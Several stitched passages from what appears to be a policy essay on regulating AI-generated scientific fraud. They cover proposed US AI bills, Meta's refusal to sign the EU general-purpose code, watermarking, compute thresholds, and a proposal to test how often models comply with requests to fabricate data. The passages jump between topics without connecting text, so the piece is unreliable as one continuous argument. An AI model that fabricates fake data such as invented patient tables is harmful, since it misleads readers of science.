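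Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December, none of them law. All would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A false paper that a user deliberately requested would probably not count as an unintended action.

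### Objections to the European rules

Meta refused to sign the 2025 code for general-purpose models. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The objection has some merit, since terms such as "systemic risk" leave a lot to interpretation. But the code is voluntary, and a company can comply with the Act another way if it can show the Commission that its method is adequate.

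Others may object that marking casts suspicion on honest scientists who have a chatbot translate their work, while fraudsters can avoid the mark by rewording their text. The exceptions for standard editing and human review only partly solve this problem. The best reply is that ordinary readers cannot see a machine-readable mark, and that editors can learn not to treat it as evidence of fraud.

The compute threshold is also a poor guide to the risk of scientific disinformation. Galactica was far below it and could still write convincing nonsense. The threshold makes more sense for weapons and cyberattacks, where the most capable models are likely to be the most dangerous. Lowering it enough to cover every model that can write a fake paper would impose all the systemic-risk duties on many small developers.

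Article 50 requires transparency and does not restrict what people use AI for, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. This restraint is defensible, though critics could argue that the Act should forbid models to produce false science. Such a ban would require an official to decide which claims are false, even while the scientific consensus was still changing.

A narrower rule would avoid most of that difficulty. A user who asks for an invented patient table to pass off as real is asking for fabrication, and recognizing this doesn't require settling a scientific dispute. Article 53 already requires providers to document their test results, and it lets the Commission update the list of required information as technology develops. The Commission could try to use that power to require providers to report how often their models comply with such requests. Open-source models below the systemic-risk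 threshold would still be exempt, and careful fraudsters would still hide their purpose. But the test would take little effort, and regulators would learn before release which models help even when the user admits to the fraud.
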